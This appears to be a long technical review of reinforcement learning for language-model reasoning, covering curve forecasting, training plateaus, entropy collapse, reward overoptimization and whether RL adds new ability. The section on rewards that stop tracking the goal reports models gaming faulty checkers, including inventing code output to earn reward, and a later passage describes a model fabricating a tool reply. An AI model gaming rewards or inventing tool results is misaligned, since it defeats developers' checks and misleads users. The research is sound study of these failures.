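Longer forecasts on ordinary runs have been much less accurate. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasting methods on 682 real training runs, including 150 RL runs from more than 20 sources. Each method received the first 20% of a run and predicted the rest, up to five times the observed training. The paper's skill score is 0 for a method that does no better than repeating the last observed value and 1 for a perfect forecast. The best curve-fitting method scored 0.62 on the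 loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning runs. On RL reward curves, the best one in the main comparison scored 0.13, so its typical error was only 13% smaller than the error from repeating the last observed value.

Large language models did better on the RL runs. Their input included the settings, a description of the experiment and parts of the code as well as the curve. The best model scored 0.43, and about a third of its advantage over curve fitting came from the description and the code. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

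This is a harder test than the one Khatri and colleagues used, because the runs came from many laboratories with different methods, many of the logs were noisy, and the first fifth of a run may end well before the curve starts to bend. A developer who has a stable method, a large set of held-out problems and a run already past its midpoint can expect a sigmoid to forecast the pass rate over the next doubling of compute to within a few points, at least on maths problems like those in training. The evidence is thinner for code, and weak for planning or other work unlike the training problems. No published test supports a forecast of a language model's pass rate at ten times the fitted RL compute.

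## Finding out why an RL run levels off

A sigmoid can forecast where a run will stop improving, but it doesn't explain why. Developers need to know the reason, because a change that helps one run can harm another. For example, Cheng and colleagues found in *IsoCompute Playbook* that a bonus for varied outputs kept training from stalling on easy problems but could destabilise it on hard ones.

### A score with no room left

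Once a model earns the full reward on nearly every rollout, training has nothing left to reinforce, even if the model could still improve at the underlying task. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which 4-billion-parameter models learned to explain decisions made under explicit rules. A reward that checked only the decision, not the reasons for it, saturated within a few steps.

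The effective maximum can also be below 100%, because answer keys and test cases contain mistakes. Suppose 3% of the answers in a key are wrong. A model that solves half the problems fails mostly through its own errors, but once it solves 97%, about half of its recorded failures come from the key. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes learning that levels off at such a "noise floor". Between major stages of training, the ZAYA1 developers refiltered their problems with the current model.

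A developer can check for this cause by running the same checkpoints on a harder test. If later checkpoints score higher than earlier ones on that test, the model was still improving and the first test could no longer measure the improvement.

### Problems that every rollout solves or fails

A group of rollouts with identical rewards contributes nothing to a GRPO update. At a success rate of 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 rollouts (0.99¹⁶) contain no success. In a batch of 48 such problems, about 41 would contribute nothing, and most of the other 7 would have a single correct rollout. At a success rate of 99%, about 85% of groups contain no failure, so they also contribute nothing. The table shows the share of groups that contain both a success and a failure.

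| Success rate | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 512 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 2% | 6% | 40% |
| 1% or 99% | 15% | 47% | 99% |
| 5% or 95% | 56% | 96% | over 99% |
| 50% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The training signal therefore shrinks as the model solves more prompts. *DAPO* (2025), a report on an open RL system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows that the share of prompts the model solves on every attempt rises throughout a run. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the term "dead zone" for the opposite case, in which the model fails every attempt at a problem. On its set of hard problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts.

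A developer can detect this cause by counting all-correct and all-wrong groups separately. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints from two versions of GRPO and found that checkpoints with more all-wrong groups performed worse, with a correlation of −0.86. This doesn't show that all-wrong groups held the model back, since a weaker model would fail more problems anyway.

The usual remedy is dynamic sampling, which discards unanimous groups and generates more until the batch is full. In the *DAPO* experiments, adding it as the last of five changes raised the AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%. It can be expensive. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that a problem with success rate p needs, on average,

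1/(p(1 − p)) − 1

rollouts before there is at least one success and one failure. That is 3 rollouts at 50%, about 100 at 1% and about 1,000 at 0.1%. The paper also warns that researchers normally count only the steps that update the model, when the number of sampling steps may be five times higher. A curve plotted against update steps can therefore hide most of the compute.

Other remedies try to avoid the wasted rollouts. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) predicts each prompt's difficulty before generating anything and keeps the prompts of medium difficulty. *Max Out GRPO Signal* gives the model the beginning of a correct solution to a hard problem. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) takes problems that the model nearly always solves and starts it from the beginning of a failed attempt, so that it has to recover.

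### How many rollouts to give each problem

Larger groups are less often unanimous, but they leave less compute for updates. Cheng and colleagues studied this trade-off in about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measured compute as the total number of rollouts:

C = B × n × M

B is the number of problems per batch, n the number of rollouts per problem, and M the number of updates. The team built two sets of maths problems based on how often the main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved them before RL. The easy set had 6,000 problems with success rates of 30% to 60%. The hard set had 5,000 problems that the model solved at most once in 16 attempts. The team tried values of n from 8 to 2,048, fitted a sigmoid to the held-out scores for each value, and noted which was best at each level of compute.

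Runs with small groups improved fastest at first but levelled off sooner, so the best group size grew with compute, up to a limit. On the easy set, with 32 problems per batch, the limit was 512, and groups of 2,048 did no better. On the hard set the limit was lower, and runs with groups of 512 finished with a worse score than runs with smaller groups. Runs with very large groups used much of their compute on problems the model still never solved, while smaller groups allowed more updates on problems where it sometimes succeeded.

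Larger groups helped for different reasons on the two sets. On easy problems, they mainly made the model more reliable, increasing the share it solved in all four attempts. On hard problems, they mainly increased pass@4 by turning up rare correct solutions. These aims conflicted on problems that the starting model had failed in all 128 attempts. With larger groups, the model solved more of these problems at least once, but its average score fell.

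In theory, more updates should help a learner with a single problem more than larger groups would. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to interference, in which progress on one task undoes progress on another. Schaul and colleagues had studied this effect in a toy problem. The model started with a success rate of at least 30% on every easy problem, but in some runs it finished with a rate near zero on a few of them. Larger groups spread the improvement more evenly across problems.

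These results only partly agree with those of Khatri and colleagues, who found that group size hardly mattered when the total batch size was fixed. Cheng and colleagues also tested a fixed batch size and found that group size did matter on easy problems, where larger groups helped if training was long enough. On hard problems, the best way to divide the batch showed no consistent pattern. Developers therefore can't assume that a group size tuned on one problem set will suit another.

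### Repeated passes over the same problems

Cheng and colleagues call eventual saturation "expected" for a fixed model and problem set. Extra rollouts make each update less noisy but add no new problems. With 6,000 training problems, the held-out score kept improving as group size increased to 512 rollouts. With 500 problems, the best group size was 256. Groups of 512 led to overfitting, where the model learned details of the training problems that did not help on others, and its held-out score fell.

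The sign of over-optimization is a training reward that keeps rising while the held-out reward stalls or drops. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a run in which a model wrote programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. The run made about 13 passes over its tasks and called the checker about 200,000 times. Held-out reward was lower than training reward on average and peaked at 0.581 at step 430. The later part of the run showed signs of over-optimization.

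Many passes over the training problems are not always harmful. For Khatri and colleagues, one pass took roughly 1,500 GPU-hours, so their 100,000 GPU-hour run probably made dozens of passes, yet its held-out pass rate kept rising. They had about 52,000 training problems, a hundred times as many as the small set that caused overfitting. The model also writes new rollouts on every pass.

The obvious remedy is to add problems, but the mix of difficulties also matters. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model only on hard problems, it got much worse at easy ones. Mixing in easy problems largely prevented this and only slightly reduced performance on hard ones, but adding very easy problems could reduce performance on both.

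### Loss of variety in the outputs

RL needs rollouts that differ from one another, but training tends to make them more alike. Researchers measure this variety by entropy. The entropy for one token is −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. In entropy collapse, entropy falls to nearly zero, so the model writes almost the same answer every time and, in most groups, every rollout gets the same reward.

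Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a relation between entropy H and the test score R:

R = −a·e^H + b

The constants a and b come from fitting the data. When H reaches zero, e^H is 1, so the predicted ceiling is b − a. According to leonericsson's notes on the paper (2025), the study covered eleven models from four families. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain.

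An invented example shows how these two figures are related. With a = 1, b = 1.6 and a starting entropy of 0.3, the model scores 25% at first and can reach at most 60%. When entropy has fallen by 73%, to 0.081, the score is 51.6%, which is 76% of the total gain. The remaining steps can add at most 8.4 points.

Cui and colleagues attribute the fall in entropy to which tokens have high advantages. Raising the probability of an already likely token concentrates the distribution, while raising that of a rare token spreads it out. In their runs, the likely tokens usually had higher advantages. Their remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, limit updates on the tokens that contribute most to the fall.

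GRPO's clipping rule adds to the problem. With the usual limit of 20%, one batch can raise a token's probability from 1% to only 1.2%, but a token at 90% can rise almost to 100%. *DAPO* therefore raised the upper limit to 28%, a change called Clip-Higher. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that clipping upward updates lowers entropy and clipping downward updates raises it, so the fall in entropy comes partly from the algorithm's settings.

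verl's *Recipe* (2025), the page on the entropy paper in the documentation of the training library verl, gives average scores over seven maths benchmarks:

| Method | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

The ceiling of b − a therefore applies only to runs in which nobody intervenes to keep entropy up. Whether low entropy causes the plateau is less certain. A model also becomes more confident as it learns the right answers, so entropy should fall in a successful run. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that one team improved performance by minimising entropy. High entropy doesn't guarantee steady improvement either. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, describes one run in which entropy stayed up while accuracy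 fluctuated, and another in which Clip-Cov helped early on but the answers later became shorter.

Low entropy is more worrying when the model is still often wrong. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with more severe entropy collapse were also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less closely.

### Numerical and algorithmic faults

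Some runs stall because the software doesn't carry out the intended update. *FP8-RL* (2026) explains the most discussed case, the numerical mismatch between the program that generates rollouts and the one that updates the model. The update is therefore computed as if a slightly different model had generated the rollouts. A consistent 0.1% error in each token's probability would change the probability of a 10,000-token rollout by a factor of about 22,000, though real errors partly cancel out.

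A developer can find this fault by comparing the probabilities that the two programs give to the same tokens. One common remedy reweights each update by the ratio of those probabilities and caps extreme ratios. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) instead attributes the mismatch to BF16, the standard 16-bit number format, and reports that switching to the more precise FP16 almost eliminates it. However, *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that its FP16 run collapsed much as its BF16 runs had. Lowering the learning rate on a schedule triggered by answer length stabilised the run. Better precision probably removes one source of instability, but others can still make a run fail.

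Ordinary design choices can also produce a plateau that looks like the model's limit. The *DAPO* team's first GRPO run reached only 30% on AIME 2024. Many training programs mark an answer wrong if it hits the length limit, even when the reasoning so far is sound. Ignoring those answers during training raised the score to 36%, and four more changes to the training of the same pretrained model raised it to 50%.

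A GRPO run can also do badly because its batches are small, which makes its updates noisy. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) in more than 1,200 runs. PPO uses a separate network, called a critic, to predict reward, and this makes its updates less noisy. For agents working in a computer terminal, PPO did better with batches of 128 rollouts, but GRPO had caught up by 2,048. The terminal experiments used one random seed per setting, so the exact batch size at which GRPO catches up is uncertain.

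### Rewards that stop tracking the goal

A reward can keep rising after the model has stopped getting better at what the developer wants. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because human judgments were too expensive to collect in large numbers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels, then trained a language model to score well on a proxy. The gold score first rose and then fell.

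The fitted law for RL is

R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score, α and β are fitted constants, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is about 2.7 times as far. Without a penalty on KL divergence, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run that peaked at step 1,000 would have lost its entire gain by about step 2,700.

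Larger proxy reward models, and more data to train them on, led to better gold scores. A penalty on KL divergence did no more than stopping early would, although the team suspected that this result depended on the settings.

Program-checked rewards have the same weakness when the checker makes systematic errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) used deliberately faulty checkers to train small models to add decimal numbers. It also used a perfect checker to compare the recorded reward with true accuracy.

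- **Delay.** Randomly flipping verdicts slowed training but hardly changed the final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers written in a certain format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid the format.
- **Plateau.** One checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave, so almost all rollouts earned a reward and training stalled.
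- **Collapse.** Another checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The models learned to write code and invent its output, and true accuracy fell almost to zero.

A checker that accepted answers containing "Certainly" caused only a plateau, because a model can add that word and still do the sum. A checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome, and a run could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first. A developer therefore can't approve a checker based only on its accuracy on the starting model's answers. A safer test is to grade a sample of rollouts throughout training with a slower, more trustworthy method and see whether those grades diverge from the checker's. These experiments used planted errors and simple arithmetic, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

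### The ceiling of one set-up and the limits of RL

A flat curve is evidence about one combination of model, problems, reward and method. A developer can test whether the plateau occurs more widely by changing one of these and continuing training from the same checkpoint.

In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had levelled off after 3,000 RL steps and continued training it in two separate runs, one with the original 16 rollouts per prompt and one with 512.

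| Rollouts per prompt | Extra hours | Maths | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0 | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 | 123 | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |
| 512 | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

With larger groups, the share of rollouts that dynamic sampling kept rose from 41% to 62%, and the GPUs generated rollouts about twice as fast. Liu and colleagues conclude that the plateau came from too little exploration, not from a fundamental limit of RL.

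The plateau in this experiment was not final, but the gains were only one to two points. At equal compute, the larger groups scored an average of 0.33 points higher across more than 10,000 results on individual problems, and on some benchmarks neither method improved consistently. Each update with the larger groups also used eight times as many rollouts in total and a higher learning rate, so group size may not fully explain the gains.

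An experiment of this kind can show that a particular ceiling was too low, but it cannot establish a limit of RL in general, because an untried method might do better.

### The supply of tasks

Even after a developer has fixed everything else, the model needs tasks to practise on. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that these tasks must be "grindable" as well as checkable by a program. A task is grindable if many copies of the model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point. GRPO requires this, and it needs more copies as success becomes rarer.

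| Task | Can someone check the result? | Can many copies start from the same point? |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problem with a known answer | Yes | Yes |
| Adding a feature to a program | Yes, with tests | Yes, by copying the software |
| Buying something on a live website | Yes | No, the site would block them |
| Buying something on a cloned website | Yes | Yes, after someone builds the clone |
| Winning a court case or an election | Yes, after months or years | No |

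Patel's main example is computer use, in which a model operates ordinary websites and applications. He says it has improved much more slowly than coding and maths even though the results are easy to check, and he attributes this partly to the difficulty of replaying the tasks. The example doesn't isolate that cause, because he also mentions that pretraining includes less good visual data and that video quickly fills the amount of input a model can handle.

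There is little evidence on cost. Patel calls building clones of applications labour-intensive but gives no price. The compute needed for practice is easier to see. Wei and colleagues allowed their terminal agents up to 65,536 tokens per attempt, compared with 4,096 for maths. They also found that GRPO needed larger batches to match PPO on longer and more complex tasks, so a developer may have to run more attempts as well as longer ones.

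Patel's argument has several replies, some of which he raises himself. He expects computer use to improve quickly once models can write faithful clones of applications, and building the clones would also give models good practice at coding. Clones would help with software but not with courts or elections. Developers can also train a model to judge work that no program can check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that agreement with the truth drops sharply when they do, which brings back the problem of rewards that stop tracking the goal.

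The most important reply is that models may not need to practise every task. On this view, which Patel attributes to the leading developers, a model trained on enough replayable tasks gains general skills that it can apply elsewhere, and it learns the details of a new job as it works. Amodei suggests something similar when he compares RL with early language models. Patel doubts that skills transfer so well. He cites Amodei's remark that models trained on short inputs may do worse on long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. The remark is about input length, so it is weak evidence about whether skills transfer from coding to, say, running a business.

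Patel says whether the skills transfer is an open empirical question. If so, developers can keep using tasks that are easy to run many times. Otherwise, progress in business, law and politics will require models that learn from far fewer attempts than current RL needs.

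## Testing whether RL adds ability or concentrates what pretraining gave

Whether skills transfer depends partly on what RL teaches a model. RL may only make a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find occasionally. In that case pretraining sets the limit, and a developer who wants to raise it eventually has to pretrain a better model. RL may instead find solutions that the pretrained model would practically never produce, and more RL could then take the model past that limit.

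*The Coverage Principle* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that coverage, the probability a pretrained model assigns to good responses, is both necessary and sufficient for later training such as RL to succeed.

### The pass@k test

Researchers usually compare a base model (the model before RL) with its RL-trained version at large values of k, the number of attempts per problem. A base model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If RL only makes such solutions more frequent, the base model should catch up as both models get more attempts. If RL has added solutions, the RL-trained model should keep its lead.

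The base model can also overtake the RL-trained model when both get more attempts per problem. Suppose the base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a test on any given attempt, and RL raises that chance to 90% on half of the problems but cuts it to zero on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained model scores 45% and the base model 1%. With 256 attempts, the RL-trained model scores 50% and the base model 92%.

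The result depends on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 23% chance of solving it within 256 attempts and a 64% chance within 1,024, so failing at a given k doesn't show that the model can't solve the problem.

### Base models that catch up

Yue and colleagues ran this test in April 2025 on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used six maths benchmarks, as well as tests of coding and of maths problems with images. The RL-trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then pulled ahead. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

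The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition maths problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection. The table gives pass rates in per cent.

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
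| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps raised pass@1 on new problems by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3 more points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. Over those 300 steps, pass@1 on the training problems rose by 16 points, so the model was increasingly learning those particular problems. With 128 problems per step, the run made about 29 passes over its training set. Some of the drop in pass@256 may therefore come from overtraining on a small set of problems.

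The RL-trained models and their starting models solved mostly the same problems. On AIME 2024, the RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and all 19 were among the 23 that the base model solved. In a sample of about 50 coding problems, a different RL-trained model solved 20, and its starting model had also solved 19 of those.

Yue and colleagues suggest why RL might be confined in this way for language models, even though game-playing systems such as AlphaGo Zero kept improving from scratch. A language model can write vastly more token sequences than a Go player has moves, so it needs pretraining to produce any that earn a reward. But pretraining also determines which sequences it tries. Those unlike its usual output are mostly nonsense, and RL makes them even rarer.

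Less varied output explains only part of the result. When the team sampled more randomly from the RL-trained model, until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Using 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 also helped a little but didn't close the gap.

Distillation, in which a model learns from worked solutions by a stronger one, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k tested, so a model of this size can learn to solve more problems than its base model does. DeepSeek had used RL to train R1, so the comparison doesn't show that RL is useless for finding new solutions.

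Even if the base model sets the limit, these RL runs ended far below it. After 450 steps, the model solved 28% of the new problems in one attempt, while the base model could solve 69% within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, and all left a gap of more than 40 points. A developer whose run levels off at such a score can't conclude that the run has used up what pretraining provided.

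### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The most direct objection to the test is that a model can guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. They call this measure CoT-Pass@K, after "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

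They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by the DAPO method, on up to 1,024 attempts per problem. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged each solution several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the RL-trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts. The gap was especially large on the 2025 exam, which was held too late for its problems to be in the base model's training data.

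The evidence for RL was weaker on the other benchmarks. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model solved the problems in only a few attempts, so RL had little to add. On Minerva, RL brought no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between Minerva, which has many physics questions with free-form answers, and the RL training, which used maths problems with whole-number answers.

They also offer a proof that GRPO favours correct reasoning even though it rewards only final answers. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use correct reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, while flawed reasoning does so 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Attempts with correct reasoning have an average advantage of +1.46, and those with flawed reasoning average −0.36. RL therefore makes correct reasoning more common on average, although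 a flawed attempt that happens to reach the right answer still gets an advantage of +1.69.

This proof starts with a model that already reasons correctly some of the time and shows that the share rises. One would expect the same if RL only concentrates existing ability, so the proof doesn't settle the dispute. The evidence that RL adds ability is the gap at 1,024 attempts, which depends on the judge. A judge distilled from DeepSeek-R1 might favour the thorough style that RL encourages and mark a terse but valid solution as incomplete. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand and tried stricter and looser rules for combining them, and they acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes.

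Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked the base model's solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and it reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them. On AIME 2024, it did so on 5 of 6 problems, excluding one unclear case. This is compatible with Wen and colleagues' finding that the base model often reasons badly, because a problem counts if even one of hundreds of solutions is sound. But six AIME problems are too few to show how much guessing inflates the scores.

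Coding gives a cleaner test, since a program is very unlikely to pass all its test cases by luck. Yue and colleagues found that base models catch up at large k there too, so guessing can't explain the whole effect. The coding evidence is also mixed, however. Wen and colleagues cite a team whose RL-trained model, AceReason-Nemotron, kept its lead on a recent version of LiveCodeBench.

### Problems with no successes before RL

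A stronger case for new ability would be a model that learns to solve problems it had never solved before. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built such a case from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about designing factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The team invented a programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have seen either in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept every tape that contains a given pattern of colours.

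Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. If those attempts were independent, its average success rate was probably below about 1 in 4,000. Ordinary GRPO failed because every rollout earned zero. The team succeeded by training in two stages:

1. The model first earned partial credit for the share of test cases its program passed. This reward stopped improving after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions.
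2. The team then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then jumped to nearly 100%.

The trained model solved all the test puzzles. Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a term for sudden improvement after a long stretch with little visible progress. A developer who extrapolated from the first 400 steps of the second stage would have predicted failure.

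The method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit rose a little but the model never produced a complete solution. Starting with easier puzzles could replace partial credit only when those puzzles resembled the target. Practice on matching patterns led to success, but practice on similarly difficult puzzles that involved reading tapes as numbers did not.

The model may already have known the parts of the solution, and partial credit may have guided it in combining them, but the base model could not have combined them in any practical number of attempts. The result is good evidence that, at least for a narrow family of tasks, the limit Yue and colleagues observed depends on the reward and the choice of problems.

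According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, May 2025) suggests that earlier experiments may have covered only a single subject and stopped before the models began to explore. Sun and colleagues write that prolonged RL training expanded what a model could solve in puzzles about shapes made of letters, where the base model did badly. Wen and colleagues add that *ProRL* also reported a loss of pass@k, so longer training did not remove the trade-off everywhere.

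*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reported higher scores at both 1 and 256 attempts for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Its method uses pass@k to find problems near or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, has a teacher guide the model on them, and then uses RL to consolidate what the model has learned. Because the teacher supplies information that the base model may lack, these gains are partly distillation and are weaker evidence of what RL can discover alone.

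### Coverage that rises on some tasks and falls on others

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng and colleagues also measured pass rates at up to 1,024 attempts for Qwen3-14B-Base and the two RL-trained versions from their scaling tests. In the table, "maths RL" is the version trained on maths, and "mixed RL" is the version trained on maths and some coding. BoxNet is a planning task in which the model moves coloured boxes to their targets.

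| Benchmark | Base, pass@1 | Maths RL, pass@1 | Base, pass@1,024 | Maths RL, pass@1,024 | Mixed RL, pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 | 95.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 60.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7 | 46.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 98.5 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 | 67.0 |

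RL raised pass@1 on every benchmark, but it lowered pass@1,024 on every maths benchmark except AIME 2025. When the team trained a second model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same maths problems, pass@1,024 fell on all three maths benchmarks. The large gain on BoxNet fits ProRL's results, since both came on tasks where the base model rarely succeeded.

Some of the differences mean very little. The base model's perfect score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, clearly comes from guessing, since random choices among four options would include the right answer within 16 attempts 99% of the time. On AIME 2024, the fall from 90% to 83% comes from two problems out of 30. The base model had solved one of them three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. Cheng and colleagues calculate a p-value of 0.5 for this change, so it could easily be chance. Even a problem with no success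 in 1,024 attempts could have a success rate of up to about 0.29%.

Individual coding problems give firmer evidence. One problem is to compute the sum of all pairwise differences in a long list of numbers, which a program can do quickly by sorting the list first. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After mixed RL, the model solved it in none, because every program it wrote was too slow. On another problem, about switching on lamps, the base model never succeeded, while the RL-trained model succeeded 74 times. Of the 377 coding problems, the model trained with mixed RL failed 22 that the base model had solved and solved 12 that the base model had not.

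Coverage can rise even while the average score falls. On BoxNet, maths RL lowered Gemma's pass@1 from 9.1% to 7.3% but raised its pass@1,024 from 16% to 30%. The model solved 14 additional problems, including one it had never solved before RL and now solved in 749 of 1,024 attempts. But it became much less reliable on the 16 problems it could already solve.

### New methods or rare ones

To see what had changed, the team collected 16 responses to each of 240 maths, science and coding questions from Qwen3-14B-Base, and another 16 from the version trained with RL on maths. A language model grouped the responses by main strategy, or "route", and a second language model checked the grouping. The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL, which suggests concentration. But 487 of the 3,840 RL responses, or 12.7%, followed a route that none of the 16 base responses to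 the same question had used.

Those routes may still have existed in the base model. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses. A second set of 16 base responses would also include some routes absent from the first. On one coding question, all 16 base responses compared positions pair by pair, while 11 of the 16 RL responses used binary search, a faster method. This shows a large change in preference, but the base model could have used binary search in up to about 17% of its attempts without it appearing in the sample.

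Cheng and colleagues prove that a model can gain or lose coverage at a fixed number of attempts just by changing how often it uses the strategies it already has. Suppose a base model uses the only workable strategy once in 10,000 attempts, which gives it a 10% chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts. If RL raises the frequency to 1 in 200, the chance becomes 99%, although the model has learned no new strategy. Even a large rise in pass@1,024, like the one on BoxNet, can therefore come from using existing strategies more often.

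The same theory explains how RL can make a model lose a good method. Suppose a model would choose strategy X 60% of the time, Y 39% and Z 1% on a new problem, and that the training problems favoured Y and Z. In the team's simplified case, RL removes X and leaves the ratio between Y and Z unchanged, so their shares become 97.5% and 2.5%. The model gets better at a problem that only Z can solve and fails completely at one that needs X. The sorting problem may be an example, though the team did not observe the model's strategy probabilities directly.

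The distinction between new and existing ability is therefore partly a matter of degree. A language model gives some probability to almost any sequence of tokens, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. Whether the base model could find the solution with a practical amount of compute matters more to a developer.

### Effects on other subjects

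If RL changes a model's general preferences among strategies, training on maths should also change its performance in other subjects, for better or worse. Cheng and colleagues tested this on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. Maths RL improved Qwen's score on 8 of them and Gemma's on 4. The table gives some of the single-attempt scores.

| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
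|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.8 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 60.2 |

The same training data moved the two models in opposite directions on planning and tool use. A habit that helps on one task can hurt on another. For example, before RL, Qwen correctly answered a ToolUse question asking for facts about axolotls with a single call to the right tool. After RL, it made the same call, but then generated a made-up reply from the tool and called it again, which made the answer wrong.

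Training on worked solutions had larger side effects than RL. Qwen scored 63.0% on AIME 2024 after training on 40,000 maths solutions selected from a larger Qwen model's output, compared with 33.1% after maths RL. But its scores fell on 10 of the 14 other benchmarks, and Gemma's fell on all 14. Cheng and colleagues argue that RL strengthens every valid strategy the model already uses, while training on worked solutions strengthens only the strategies in those solutions.

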